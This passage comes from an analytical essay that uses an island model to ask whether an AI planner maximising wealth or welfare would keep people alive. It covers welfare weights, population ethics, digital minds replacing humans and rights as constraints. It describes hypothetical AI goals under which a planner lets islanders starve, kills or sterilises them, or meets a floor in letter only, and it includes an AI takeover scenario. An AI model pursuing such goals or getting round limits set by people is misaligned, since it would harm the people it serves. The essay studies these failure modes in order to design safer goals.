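
The player piano illustrates both sides of this dispute. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that hotels and bars still hire pianists, while the player piano, which was supposed to replace them, has almost disappeared. Recordings have competed with live musicians much more seriously, even though a recording is less like a pianist than a player piano is. Trammell argues that the competition may come from goods that nobody would think of as a replacement.

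Albrecht takes the argument seriously, but thinks it holds only if new machine-made goods draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. If people still want human company in even a few areas, some demand for human work remains.

We can't tell how much past spending on services reflects a preference for human work, because until now only people could do jobs like nursing and teaching. The art experiments measure this preference directly, but only for one kind of product and against today's alternatives. Trammell grants that people already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play it, so some spending of this kind seems likely to last.

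Albrecht and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Albrecht mainly denies that demand for human work will fall to zero. Trammell predicts that labour's share of income will approach zero, but he takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall. He also says a share staying below 5% would have much the same consequences for who holds power and wealth, and Albrecht's figure is 4.5%. Even a larger share might not help most workers, because Trammell suggests that nearly all of it could go to a few star entertainers.

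### Demand requires people whose wishes count

Everyone in this dispute assumes that people own the wealth and decide how to spend it. *Don't write off human labor yet* makes this assumption explicit by stating that human work can survive only if human preferences, not those of machines, determine what the market demands.

*What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why some work would be left for people even if machines could do everything. People would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, customers might prefer a human for others, and it might be morally wrong to give some tasks to a machine. The strict planner has no preference for human company and no moral objection to machines, so only comparative advantage matters to it, and what a person produces that way isn't enough to cover their upkeep.

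Demand for human work could also collapse in a market if the owners were enough like the planner. Trammell expects some rich people to compete for status by owning more than their rivals, and wealth to collect over time in the hands of those who reinvest the most. He writes that, in principle, two people competing to own the most capital could be enough to drive labour's share of income to zero. This could happen even if both liked music, as long as they preferred to spend their money on another factory rather than a concert.

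A pianist on the island would be in a similar position. The other 999 islanders have nothing to pay her with, even if they love her playing and prefer it to any robot's, and a concert adds nothing to the material wealth that the planner maximises. Their enjoyment could help keep her alive only if the planner's goal gave it some weight, and in that case the planner would already have a reason to feed all the islanders, including those who can't play.

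## Adding human welfare to the planner's goal

Christiano suggested that even a faint concern for people might be enough to protect them. How faint it can be depends partly on how the planner combines that concern with its other aims. It also matters whether the planner cares about the people now alive or about welfare in general. (The island calculations are again illustrations.)

### The economist's usual planner

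Economists usually give their planner a goal in which only human consumption counts. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write it as

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) M dt, where dK/dt = Y − C − δK

C is human consumption at time t, and u(C) is the welfare that people get from it. The discount rate, ρ, gives later welfare less weight, and M is the probability that humanity has survived to time t. In the second formula, the stock of equipment, K, grows by the part of output, Y, that people don't consume, minus wear and tear at the rate δ.

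K doesn't appear in the first formula, so machines matter only through what they let people consume later. Unlike Posner's measure, the formula counts consumption whether or not anyone can pay for it.

Welfare usually rises more slowly than consumption. A common choice for u is the logarithm, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, solve such a problem for an economy whose output is proportional to its equipment. With no end date, the planner lets people consume the same fraction of its resources every year, and that fraction depends only on the discount rate.

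At a discount rate of 3%, the fraction is about 2.9%. The island has about 5 million units of equipment and produces another 500,000 in the first year, so the islanders would get about 160,000 units in total, or 160 each. That is more than ten times their upkeep, and this amount would grow by nearly 7% a year. None of them produces enough to cover their upkeep, but this planner feeds them anyway because it values their consumption and uses the machines to provide it.

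Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that runs the economy to maximise the number of paperclips. People would die immediately, because their food takes resources that could make paperclips. The strict planner is much the same, with machines in place of paperclips.

Smaller mistakes in the goal can also be fatal. If the goal includes everything people consume except fresh water, the AI cuts the water supply as far as it can. If it can't yet provide everything else without the water, people survive until it invents a way to do so. A goal can also include too much, such as an addictive drug that eventually kills its users. Or a goal can be right at first and become wrong later, if growth turns out to increase the risk of extinction and nobody can change the goal.

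Even a planner with the right goal can neglect the people alive today if it doesn't discount the future. In an earlier paper, *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon*, Nakano and Nishimura (2016) show that a planner who treats all years equally spends only a small part of its resources in the first year of a long plan, such as a hundredth if the plan covers 100 years. On the island, the first year's share would fall below the islanders' upkeep if the plan covered more than about 367 years.

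Under the formula, later generations live very well, but it leaves out that people who starve in the first year have no descendants. A planner that took this into account would give the early generations just enough to survive.

### How much weight welfare needs

Now suppose that the planner still wants final wealth but cares about people as well. For a single person, its goal is

maximise K_T + λ × (ln c_0 + ln c_1 + … + ln c_T)

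where K_T is wealth at the horizon, c_t is what the person consumes in year t, and λ is the welfare weight, the amount of final wealth the planner would give up for one unit of welfare.

A unit that the person consumes in year t would otherwise have grown into (1 + g)^(T−t) units by the horizon. One more unit of consumption raises ln c_t by about 1/c_t, which is worth λ/c_t to the planner. The planner increases consumption until the gain equals the cost:

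λ / c_t = (1 + g)^(T−t), so c_t = λ / (1 + g)^(T−t)

If machines grow by 30% a year and the horizon is 50 years away, each unit consumed in the first year reduces final wealth by 1.3^50, or about 498,000, units. The person therefore gets enough to live on in the first year only if λ is at least about 500,000 times their upkeep. The next table shows consumption as a multiple of upkeep for that weight and for a smaller one.

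| Year | Final wealth lost per unit consumed | Consumption if λ is 1,000 times upkeep | Consumption if λ is 500,000 times upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498,000 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10 | 36,100 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 20 | 2,620 | 0.4 | 190 |
| 30 | 190 | 5 | 2,600 |
| 40 | 14 | 73 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

With the smaller weight, the planner intends to give the person a thousand times their upkeep in the final year. But the first year in which it provides enough to live on is year 24, more than two decades after the person has died.

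This calculation treats each year as a separate decision. A planner that looked ahead might feed people at a loss in the early years so that they would be alive later, when making them better off would reduce final wealth much less. Suppose that welfare is zero both for the dead and for people on bare upkeep, and that people produce nothing. The planner would then keep people alive if λ were at least about 15,000 times their upkeep. At that weight, it would keep them on bare upkeep for the first 14 years and give them more afterwards. This weight is far less than 500,000, but it is still large.

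The required weight also depends on the horizon and the growth rate. If the horizon were ten years later, the weight needed to feed someone in the first year would be about 14 times as large. If machines grew by 10% a year instead of 30%, a 50-year plan would need a weight of only 117 times upkeep. A planner who keeps people alive when machines grow slowly could therefore let them starve under faster growth, even with the same weight on their welfare.

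### Wealth with diminishing returns

These weights are large partly because final wealth is so large. At 10% growth, keeping all the islanders costs the planner 2.2% of final wealth, which is about 13 million units over 50 years and about 1.5 billion over 100. A planner who counts units must therefore give the islanders' welfare more than a hundred times as much weight to keep them under the 100-year plan. Measured as a share of final wealth, the loss is the same under both plans.

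We can describe the second kind of planner by using the logarithm of final wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to it. For a planner who wants nothing but wealth, this makes no difference, because the plan with the most wealth also has the highest logarithm. For a planner who also cares about one person, the goal is now

maximise ln K_T + λ × (sum of ln c_t)

where λ is now measured in units of the logarithm of wealth.

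We can solve this backwards from the end, as Nakano and Nishimura do for a planner who values only consumption. With one year left and resources K, the planner chooses consumption c to maximise λ ln c + ln(K − c). The growth of what remains adds the same amount whatever c is, so we can ignore it. The best choice is c = λK / (1 + λ). With n years left, it is

c = λK / (1 + nλ)

If nλ is well below 1, consumption is roughly λ times current wealth. With a λ of 0.001 and 50 years left, the planner spends 0.095% of its wealth on the person in the first year. The growth rate doesn't affect this share.

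Consumption then grows at the rate g, as under the first goal, but from a different starting level. A planner who counts units works backwards from an enormous final stock and may initially give people far less than they need, while one who thinks in proportions starts from what the planner has today.

On the island, giving everyone their upkeep in the first year takes 15,000 units out of about 5.5 million, or 0.27%. For a 50-year plan, this requires a λ of about 3.2 millionths for each islander. Final wealth would then be about 14% lower than if the planner had spent nothing on people. This is much more than 2.2% because the islanders' consumption grows with the economy. In the last year, each would get more than 100 times their original upkeep. They would still have enough to eat even if scarce land made upkeep rise as fast as wealth.

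The societies in Christiano's examples seem closer to a planner who thinks in proportions. If an AI valued people in that way, his argument would be fairly strong, at least once the AI was rich enough to feed everyone with a tiny share of its wealth. But if it valued every extra unit of wealth equally, a slight concern for people would do little for those alive when fast growth began.

### Choosing how many people to keep

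So far we have assumed a fixed number of people, but a planner who controls food and births can change that number. The planner then has to decide whether a life with only enough to survive has any value.

Measuring welfare as the logarithm of consumption doesn't settle whether the planner would keep people alive. In their 2016 paper, Nakano and Nishimura warn that this measure is negative whenever consumption is below one unit, which can make having no people score best. The result could therefore depend on whether the planner measures food in kilograms or tonnes. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by dividing consumption by the minimum a person needs to survive, so welfare is zero at that minimum.

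Suppose the planner sets aside 15,000 units a year for people, just enough to keep all 1,000 islanders on bare upkeep, and measures each person's welfare as ln(c/15). If it maximises total welfare and keeps N people, that total is

N × ln(1,000 / N)

With all 1,000 islanders alive, the total is zero. It is highest with 368 people, who each get about 41 units, or 2.72 times their upkeep. The planner would therefore let 632 people starve, even though it has enough to keep everyone alive.

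Nakano and Nishimura (2024) find a similar result for successive generations. Their planner divides 150 units of non-growing resources between generations. It does best with about 55 generations, each consuming 2.72 times the level at which a life has zero value to the planner. It then creates no more generations, which Nakano and Nishimura call "altruistic termination". If the resources grew and the planner weighted all generations equally, it would have no reason to stop.

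These numbers depend heavily on which lives count as good. If a life on 5 units were neutral, a life on 15 would be well worth living, and the planner would keep all 1,000 islanders on bare upkeep. If it had more resources, it would add people rather than feed the existing ones better. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "the repugnant conclusion" to the extreme version, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

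A planner could avoid that by maximising average welfare, but it would then give all 15,000 units to one person. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI with this goal would aim for a small population and might use "anything from birth control policies to outright killing" to reach it.

Whether a planner that maximises average welfare would kill people depends on how it calculates the average. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that if it averages over the people alive in one period, it should painlessly kill anyone whose welfare is below the average, as long as nobody else is affected. If it averages over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives, killing someone shortens their life but doesn't remove them from the average. The planner then has no reason to kill anyone who would otherwise live well, unless the food saved would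 do others more good.

Blackorby and colleagues prefer a third rule, which values each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. If a person needs 30 units a year to reach that level, the planner would keep 184 people alive on about 82 units each.

| What the planner maximises | People kept | Consumption each |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, a life on 15 units is neutral | 368 | 41 |
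| Total welfare, a life on 5 units is neutral | 1,000 | 15 |
| Welfare above a critical level, which people reach at 30 units | 184 | 82 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 15,000 |

The critical level rules out the repugnant conclusion, because adding a life barely worth living lowers the total. But it leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding many whose lives are worth living but fall below the critical level.

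Blackorby and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions while meeting several other conditions they find attractive. One of these is that the ranking of two plans should not depend on the welfare of people whom neither plan affects, such as Euclid, who died long ago. Some people would rather accept the repugnant conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) mentions an argument that avoiding it should not be the main aim of population ethics.

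With the same 15,000 units to spend, a planner who cares about welfare might keep all the islanders alive or only one, depending on the rule it follows. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much to the islanders as the amount the planner is willing to spend.

### Replacing people with more efficient minds

*Population Ethics*, an introduction to the subject, notes that the total view makes no distinction between improving the world by making people's lives better and improving it by adding more people with good lives. The view also gives the planner no reason to prefer the present islanders to other beings who could live better on the same resources.

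Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could get far more welfare from a given amount of resources than people can. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. If that assumption is wrong, many theories of welfare would give the planner no reason to replace anyone with digital minds.

One reason is that digital minds could take little energy to run. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Given enough hardware, digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, so they could fit more experience into each year.

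They might also enjoy life more. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end someone's chances of having children, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. A designer wouldn't have to copy any of this. If welfare means getting what you want, a designer could even make minds that want only for someone to press a particular red button once.

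Not all of these possibilities matter on every theory of welfare. But Shulman and Bostrom think the possibilities together make it fairly likely that digital minds could do much better than people on most popular theories. They write that if such minds already existed, a simple utilitarian would give them all our resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

The economist's usual planner wouldn't stop feeding people, because its goal includes only human consumption. But a planner who maximised the welfare of all conscious beings would stop feeding an islander if the same resources could support 120 digital minds with equally good lives, for much the same reason that the strict planner prefers robots.

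*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh people. A single mind might get more welfare from a resource than any person could, or many ordinary minds might get more between them. The distinction matters if we compare claims one at a time, since none of 120 ordinary minds has a stronger claim than the islander, but it makes no difference to a planner who adds up everyone's welfare.

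A critical level gives people who are already alive some protection. Thornley compares resuming an existing person's life with creating a new person whose life would be slightly better. The total view favours the new person. Critical-level views can favour the existing person, because they subtract the critical level from the welfare of a new life but count the welfare in an existing person's extra years in full.

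Suppose an islander gets 1 unit of welfare a year, a digital mind would get 1.2 from the same resources, and the critical level is 10 units over a lifetime. The digital mind's extra 0.2 units a year would take 50 years to offset the critical level, so the planner would keep an islander who had 40 years left to live. But when that islander died, the planner would replace them with a digital mind rather than a baby, since the critical level would apply to either new life.

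Even the living islander is safe from replacement only while the digital mind's advantage is small. If the same resources could support 120 digital minds, each with 1 unit of welfare a year, replacing the islander would give the planner a net gain after just over ten years.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise rather than letting humanity die out. Digital minds would get 99.99% of all resources and people would get 0.01%. This would produce nearly as much total welfare as giving digital minds everything. It could also be nearly as good for people as keeping everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the economy many orders of magnitude richer.

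At the island's current output, 0.01% is 50 units, enough for three people. Output would have to grow 300-fold for that share to feed all 1,000, which would take about 60 years at 10% growth. The islanders would need a larger share until then. A planner who cared only about total welfare would reject the compromise, since it is still slightly worse than giving digital minds everything. The proposal makes more sense for people who are choosing a planner's goal and aren't sure which theory is right.

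### Valuing welfare and valuing survival

A planner who maximises human welfare can still take great risks with human lives. Growiec and Prettner compare a safe future in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which an AI takes over and either raises growth to 30% or immediately kills everyone. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption and the discount rate is 3%, their planner prefers the takeover as long as the chance of extinction is below about 45%.

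They prefer a formula in which welfare rises more slowly than the logarithm and has an upper limit, because it fits most estimates of how people feel about risk. With a typical version of this formula, the planner accepts only about a 0.28% risk to people's lives, because once people are well off, it gains little by making them richer and loses a great deal if they die. The logarithm has no upper limit, so enough extra consumption can outweigh almost any risk to people's lives.

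To protect people alive now, the planner needs a goal that gives their lives special importance. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". A planner who followed this strictly would have no reason to create digital minds, and would have a reason not to if creating them harmed the islanders.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would reject that, though many might accept giving some extra weight to people who already exist. The strict view also protects humans less once digital minds exist, because those minds then have claims of their own.

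Caring about particular people doesn't change how much wealth a planner gives up to keep them alive. If the planner measures wealth by counting units and expects it to grow 30% a year for 50 years, each unit spent on the islanders in the first year still reduces final wealth by about 500,000 units.

A planner that cared only about the survival of the present islanders would have no reason to give them more than they need to stay alive. If it cared only about their welfare, it might feed them very well, but it would let them have children only if that made them happier.

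## Setting a minimum that wealth cannot override

A planner that weighs people's welfare against wealth may still let them starve if feeding them takes too much wealth. A floor instead guarantees each person a minimum of consumption or resources, regardless of the wealth lost. The planner first discards every plan that breaks the floor, then chooses the remaining plan with the most final wealth. On the island, it would discard plan B, which stops growing food, no matter how much equipment that plan would add.

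The planner can still calculate how much final wealth it loses by feeding people. A planner with a welfare weight compares that loss with the value it places on feeding them, while a planner with a floor must provide the minimum however large the loss is.

For any single plan, some welfare weight would lead to the same choices as the floor. But that weight depends on the growth rate and the horizon, whereas the floor doesn't need adjusting when growth speeds up.

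### Rights as limits on a goal

Philosophers draw the same distinction when they write about rights. Robert Nozick treated rights as side-constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, and Dworkin called them trumps over collective goals (Brink, 2023, *Two Conceptions of Rights*). Nozick's reason was that people are separate from one another, so using a person for other people's ends ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022).

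Protecting as many rights as possible is a goal, not a constraint. A planner told to minimise the number of people who fall below the floor over the next century might starve 100 islanders now if building machines instead of feeding them could save 200 people later. A floor that acts as a constraint forbids starving the 100. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Nozick thought that we don't calculate the effects of respecting rights before deciding whether to respect them.

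Brink also distinguishes absolute constraints, which no amount of good can justify breaking, from moderate ones, which can be broken when enough is at stake. A moderate constraint could forbid a surgeon from killing one patient to save two, yet allow killing one innocent person to save a very large number. Brink thinks a sensible morality uses moderate constraints.

A moderate constraint is risky in a planner's instructions if its threshold is an amount of wealth, because growth can raise the stakes above any fixed amount. At 10% growth, a minimum that could be overridden to avoid a loss of 100 million units would protect the islanders under a 50-year plan but not under a 100-year one. An exception that applied only when it would save other people's lives would not have this flaw.

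Nozick's own constraints forbid harming people but don't require helping them, so a planner could obey them without feeding anyone. Further notes from Pomona College consider whether the claims of the needy could be side-constraints too. The difficulty is that it isn't clear what any one person must do to avoid violating the rights of someone who falls into need halfway around the world. But on the island, one planner controls all the food, so it is clear who has to supply it.

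### What a floor costs

Suppose that N people do no work, and that the planner sets aside their upkeep, s each, at the start of every year and reinvests the rest. Wealth then follows

K(t+1) = (1 + g) × (K(t) − Ns)

By the horizon, the first year's upkeep would have grown into Ns(1 + g)^T, the second year's into Ns(1 + g)^(T−1), and so on. Without the floor, final wealth would have been K(0)(1 + g)^T. Adding up the lost amounts and dividing by that total gives the share of final wealth that the planner loses:

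Ns(1 + g) / (gK(0)) × (1 − 1/(1 + g)^T)

Over a long horizon, the last bracket approaches 1, so the loss approaches Ns(1 + g)/(gK(0)). If upkeep takes 1% of initial wealth and machines grow by 30% a year, this is 0.01 × 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3%. (The calculations in this section are again illustrations.)

| Years since the start | Share of current wealth needed for that year's upkeep | Wealth lost so far, compared with no floor |
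|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 0.000002% | 4.3% |

The yearly burden shrinks towards zero, but the planner never makes up for the machines it didn't build in the early years. Its wealth stays 4.3% behind, and it reaches any given level of wealth about nine weeks later than it otherwise would.

Faster growth reduces the share of final wealth that the same floor would take, from 34% at 3% growth to 11% at 10% growth.

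On the island, annual upkeep is 0.3% of the initial 5 million units, so at 10% growth the floor reduces final wealth by 3.3%, or by 2.4% after counting the islanders' work. The earlier figure of 2.2% was slightly lower because that calculation deducted upkeep at the end of each year.

These results assume that upkeep stays the same. If it rises by a fixed percentage each year, h, the long-run loss becomes Ns(1 + g)/((g − h)K(0)). For example, if upkeep rises by 20% a year and machines grow by 30%, a floor that starts at 1% of wealth reduces final wealth by 13%. If upkeep rises as fast as wealth, the planner spends 1% of its wealth on people every year, and after 50 years it has 39% less than it would have had without the floor.

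### When the floor is unaffordable

With constant upkeep, the planner can keep to the floor for ever only if

Ns ≤ gK(0) / (1 + g)

If wealth grows by 30% a year, the planner can spend up to 23% of initial wealth on upkeep each year without its wealth shrinking. At 3% growth, the limit is only 2.9%. Above the limit, wealth shrinks every year until the planner can no longer feed everyone. At 10% growth, for example, the limit is 9.1%. If the floor required 10% of initial wealth each year, the planner could pay for it for only 25 years.

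The risk of failing to meet the minimum is greatest at the start, when the planner has the least wealth. In the table above, if growth fell after 20 years to 0.01% a year, the planner could still meet the minimum, provided upkeep hadn't risen.

The planner also needs an instruction for years in which no plan meets the floor, such as after a failed harvest. It could try to get as close as possible in more than one way. If there were food for 800 of the 1,000 islanders, equal shares might slowly starve everyone, while full shares for 800 would leave 200 with nothing. Brink accepts that basic rights can conflict, and writes that resolving the conflicts correctly lets us identify "fine print" rights. Someone would have to write those rights into the planner's instructions before the harvest failed.

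### Goods, money or land

The planner could guarantee each person a list of goods, such as food, a home and medical care. Everyone would then have food even if prices rose, but a standard ration may not suit someone with diabetes, and a list drawn up today may leave out a medicine discovered later.

A money income lets people choose what to buy, but a fixed payment can stop covering what they need. Suppose the planner pays each islander 15 units a year and charges them the value of what the resources they use would otherwise have produced. At first, food costs 10 units and everything else they need costs 5. If better robots then raise the yield of a hectare from 50 units to 500, food costs 100, and an islander who spent the whole payment on food would get 15% of the food they need.

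*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* makes the same objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that if the economy grew mainly through online services while food stayed scarce and its price kept rising, a minute share might not keep people alive. He compares this to the role of biofuels in recent famines, where demand for fuel competed with people's need for food.

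Raising the payment with prices helps only if the planner uses the prices of what islanders need. Suppose food makes up a tenth of all spending in the economy and becomes ten times more expensive, while everything else becomes ten times cheaper. Average prices rise by only 9%, but the cost of an islander's upkeep rises from 15 to 100.5.

| How the planner adjusts the payment | New payment | New cost of upkeep |
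|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15 | 100.5 |
| With average prices | 16.35 | 100.5 |
| With the prices of what islanders need | 100.5 | 100.5 |

Germany has made versions of the first two mistakes. Its constitution guarantees a minimum standard of living, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) found that cash benefits for asylum seekers were "evidently insufficient" because they hadn't changed since 1993, although the law allowed the government to raise them with the cost of living. Two years earlier, the court had rejected the way legislators updated the general benefit because they used an index tied to gross wages and pension contributions, which had no connection with what people needed to live (press release, *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code of Social Law*, 2010). If AGI lowered wages while food became more expensive, a minimum linked to wages would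 fall just when people needed more.

The third option is to reserve land and energy for people. At the original yields, the island's food takes 200 hectares, and the islanders' other needs use resources as productive as another 100 hectares. The planner could therefore set aside 300 hectares, or equivalent supplies of land and power. The islanders could still grow their food on the reserved land even if a hectare became a thousand times as valuable to robots.

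But a reserve protects only what it includes. Robots could divert the stream that waters the fields or put up buildings that shade them. People also need tools, seeds and medicine to make use of land, and a fixed reserve provides less for each person as the population grows. A more reliable minimum would guarantee amounts of goods and services, reserve land, water and power to supply them, and let people exchange what they receive.

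### Meeting the floor in letter only

A planner that must meet a minimum still wants as much wealth as possible, so it will comply in whatever way uses the least wealth. If the rule is only that each person must receive 15 units a year, the planner can comply by ensuring that there are no people. It could kill the islanders or, if the rules forbade that, prevent them from having children. Requiring an average of 15 units per person wouldn't protect people either, because the planner could give one islander 15,000 and the rest nothing.

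The floor therefore has to protect the number of people as well as what each of them gets. A fixed minimum of 1,000 people would stop the planner from letting the population die out, but if the islanders wanted smaller families, the planner might force them to have more children. It would be better to forbid the planner to reduce the population, let the islanders decide how many children to have, and extend the floor to every child. The population could then fall only through the islanders' own choices.

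Letting the population grow takes little extra wealth while machines grow quickly. At 30% growth, a population rising by 2% a year would increase the floor's share of final wealth from 4.3% to 4.6%. This couldn't continue for ever, because each islander uses the equivalent of 0.3 hectares, and at that rate of population growth they would need the whole island in a little under 180 years. They would eventually have to limit their numbers or accept a lower floor, and the floor should be worded so that they, rather than the planner, make that decision.

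The planner could also save resources by narrowing who counts as a person. Germany's 1993 law creating separate benefits for asylum seekers at first covered a few groups who were likely to stay only briefly. Legislators extended it several times, and by 2009 it applied to almost 150,000 people, more than two-thirds of whom had been in the country for over six years. Adults received €40.90 a month for personal needs, about a third of what the general welfare rules would have given them.

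Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2012 that foreigners living in the country have the same right to a minimum as Germans, and that legislators may pay a group less only if they can show its needs are lower. ESCR-Net's *Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court in the proceeding 1 BvL 10/10* quotes the court as saying that human dignity "may not be relativised by migration-policy considerations". The International Commission of Jurists notes that the ruling also bars legislators from basing benefits on the lower living standards of other countries. The islanders would need a similar rule that covered everyone, whatever their status, and gave the planner no power to reclassify them.

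Widening the definition can be as dangerous as narrowing it. If digital minds counted towards a minimum of 1,000 people, and each used a 120th of an islander's energy, the planner could meet the minimum with the energy that about eight islanders use. A minimum meant to protect human beings has to count them separately, whatever protection it gives to other minds.

Finally, the planner could keep everyone barely alive, perhaps sedated in dormitories and fed through tubes. The German right covers not only survival but also, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2010), "a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life". Legislators have to update the benefits regularly and take account of how developed the country is. If the islanders' floor rose in full proportion to wealth, it would take much more from the planner than a fixed ration would, as the 39% loss over 50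 years shows.

A right to take part in society is harder to measure than a food ration. In 2010, the court objected to how legislators had calculated the benefit of €345 a month for a single adult, though it did not find the amount clearly too low and had no power to set another. Legislators had made deductions for items such as furs and gliders without checking whether the poorest households bought any, and had left out education. They had also given children under 14 a flat 60% of the adult rate without finding out what children need, such as exercise books and calculators. A good minimum would therefore require the planner to publish its calculations and base them on people's actual needs.

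For the island, the wording might be:

> Each year, every human living on the island, including every child, must receive what they need to stay healthy and take part in community life. The planner may not shorten anyone's life, prevent or force births, remove anyone from the island against their will, or decide who counts as human.

A court would still have to interpret "take part", and somebody would have to make the planner obey.

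### Whether rights fit inside a maximising framework

In *Individual Rights and Collective Rationality* (Hofstra Law Review, Volume 10, Issue 2, 1982), the legal scholar Bruce Chapman argues that rights cannot sensibly be part of any kind of maximisation, and that this makes Posner's defence of wealth maximisation suspect.

Chapman relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who illustrated it with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let a less inhibited man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, only the less inhibited man reads it, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

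To maximise anything, we need a ranking with a best outcome. Respecting the prude's right to decide means ranking nobody reading the book above the prude reading it. Respecting the other man's right means ranking him reading it above nobody reading it. But both men rank the prude reading it above the other man reading it. These rankings form a circle, so no outcome is best. In his CV, Chapman (2021) describes a related claim from his 1979 dissertation, that the consistency social choice theory requires of collective decisions commits it to judging actions by their consequences alone.

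Nozick answered Sen by taking rights out of the ranking. People exercise their rights first, which rules out some outcomes, and society ranks only those that remain. This is constrained maximisation, which economists routinely use, as when they assume that a household buys what it likes best within its budget. The two men in Sen's example may still end up with one outcome when both would prefer another, but that doesn't matter to a planner who wants only wealth.

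This seems to me a good answer for a food ration, since the planner can subtract the ration and maximise what is left. It is less complete for the freedom to have children, because the planner can influence choices it is not allowed to make. It could build only one-room flats, or offer large payments to people who agree to be sterilised. The mathematics is consistent, but a maximiser has a reason to get around any right that limits the wealth it can produce.

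### Aiming for enough

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing maximisation with "satisficing", which means meeting needs sufficiently while respecting limits. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. Under satisficing, several thresholds have to hold at once, and a surplus of one thing, such as solar panels, can't make up for a shortage of another, such as food.

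O'Neill and colleagues use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as their model. Its inner ring is a social foundation below which nobody should fall, and its outer ring is a ceiling on environmental damage. To stay below the ceiling, they suggest taxes on environmental damage and physical caps on resources, including limits on data centres' energy use and "compute budgets" for AI. A cap resembles a floor because no gain justifies exceeding it, whereas a planner that gains enough from using a resource will pay the tax, which makes the tax more like a welfare weight.

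Caps reduce the planner's wealth far more than floors do. At 10% annual growth, the island's wealth would multiply 117-fold in 50 years. The floor alone would leave the planner with about 97% of that amount, while a cap that stopped growth once wealth had doubled would leave less than 2%.

People could lose from a cap as well, since a richer economy could afford better medicine, a higher minimum or more children. O'Neill and colleagues don't estimate how much their proposal would reduce output. They cite research suggesting that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met. If that is right, the loss to people would be much smaller than the loss of output.

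People would gain a planner with less reason to look for loopholes. Once it had met its thresholds, it would not benefit from giving the islanders less. O'Neill and colleagues write that a catastrophe like the paperclip maximiser is "harder to imagine" if an AI's task is to provide enough for everyone than if it is to maximise GDP. That is plausible, but it depends on the details of the goal. A planner told to maximise the chance that the thresholds always hold might keep building up reserves, and only the cap would stop it.

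The effect of a cap also depends on which uses of the resource it covers. If it limited all the island's electricity, heating houses would leave less for the robots, so keeping people alive would mean giving up more wealth. If it limited only the robots' electricity, the planner would give up much less by heating houses, because the robots couldn't use that power anyway. The data-centre limits that O'Neill and colleagues suggest are of this second kind.

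Pueyo, who also favours an economy that doesn't pursue growth, doubts that minimum constraints would be enough in a market. He expects competition to favour the firms that grow fastest, and thinks governments may be unable to control them all. He would therefore change what firms compete for. One approach he considers promising is a "common good balance sheet", which rates firms on their social and environmental performance so that customers, investors and governments can favour those that score well.

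## Giving people income through ownership and taxes

Suppose many owners, rather than one planner, control the island's land and robots and trade in markets, and a state can tax them. An islander whose work adds less than their upkeep can then live on income other than wages. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so most people would have to own some of it or receive part of its owners' income.

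Most people still live on wages, though Fortune (2026) reports that workers' share of US income has fallen to its lowest level on record. Capital ownership is much more unequal than wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that everyone has one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, the figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

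### How people's share of ownership changes

Suppose that people's wealth earns a return of r a year, that they consume a fraction m of it, and that the economy's total wealth grows at the rate g. People's wealth then grows at r − m. The human ownership share is people's wealth divided by total wealth, so it changes at the yearly rate

r − m − g

The result for the case in which r equals g comes from Sharma (2026). The two cancel, and the share falls at the rate m, however fast the economy grows. If people consume 3% of their wealth each year, their share halves every 23 years. (The calculations in this section are illustrations, and those that use this formula treat growth as continuous.)

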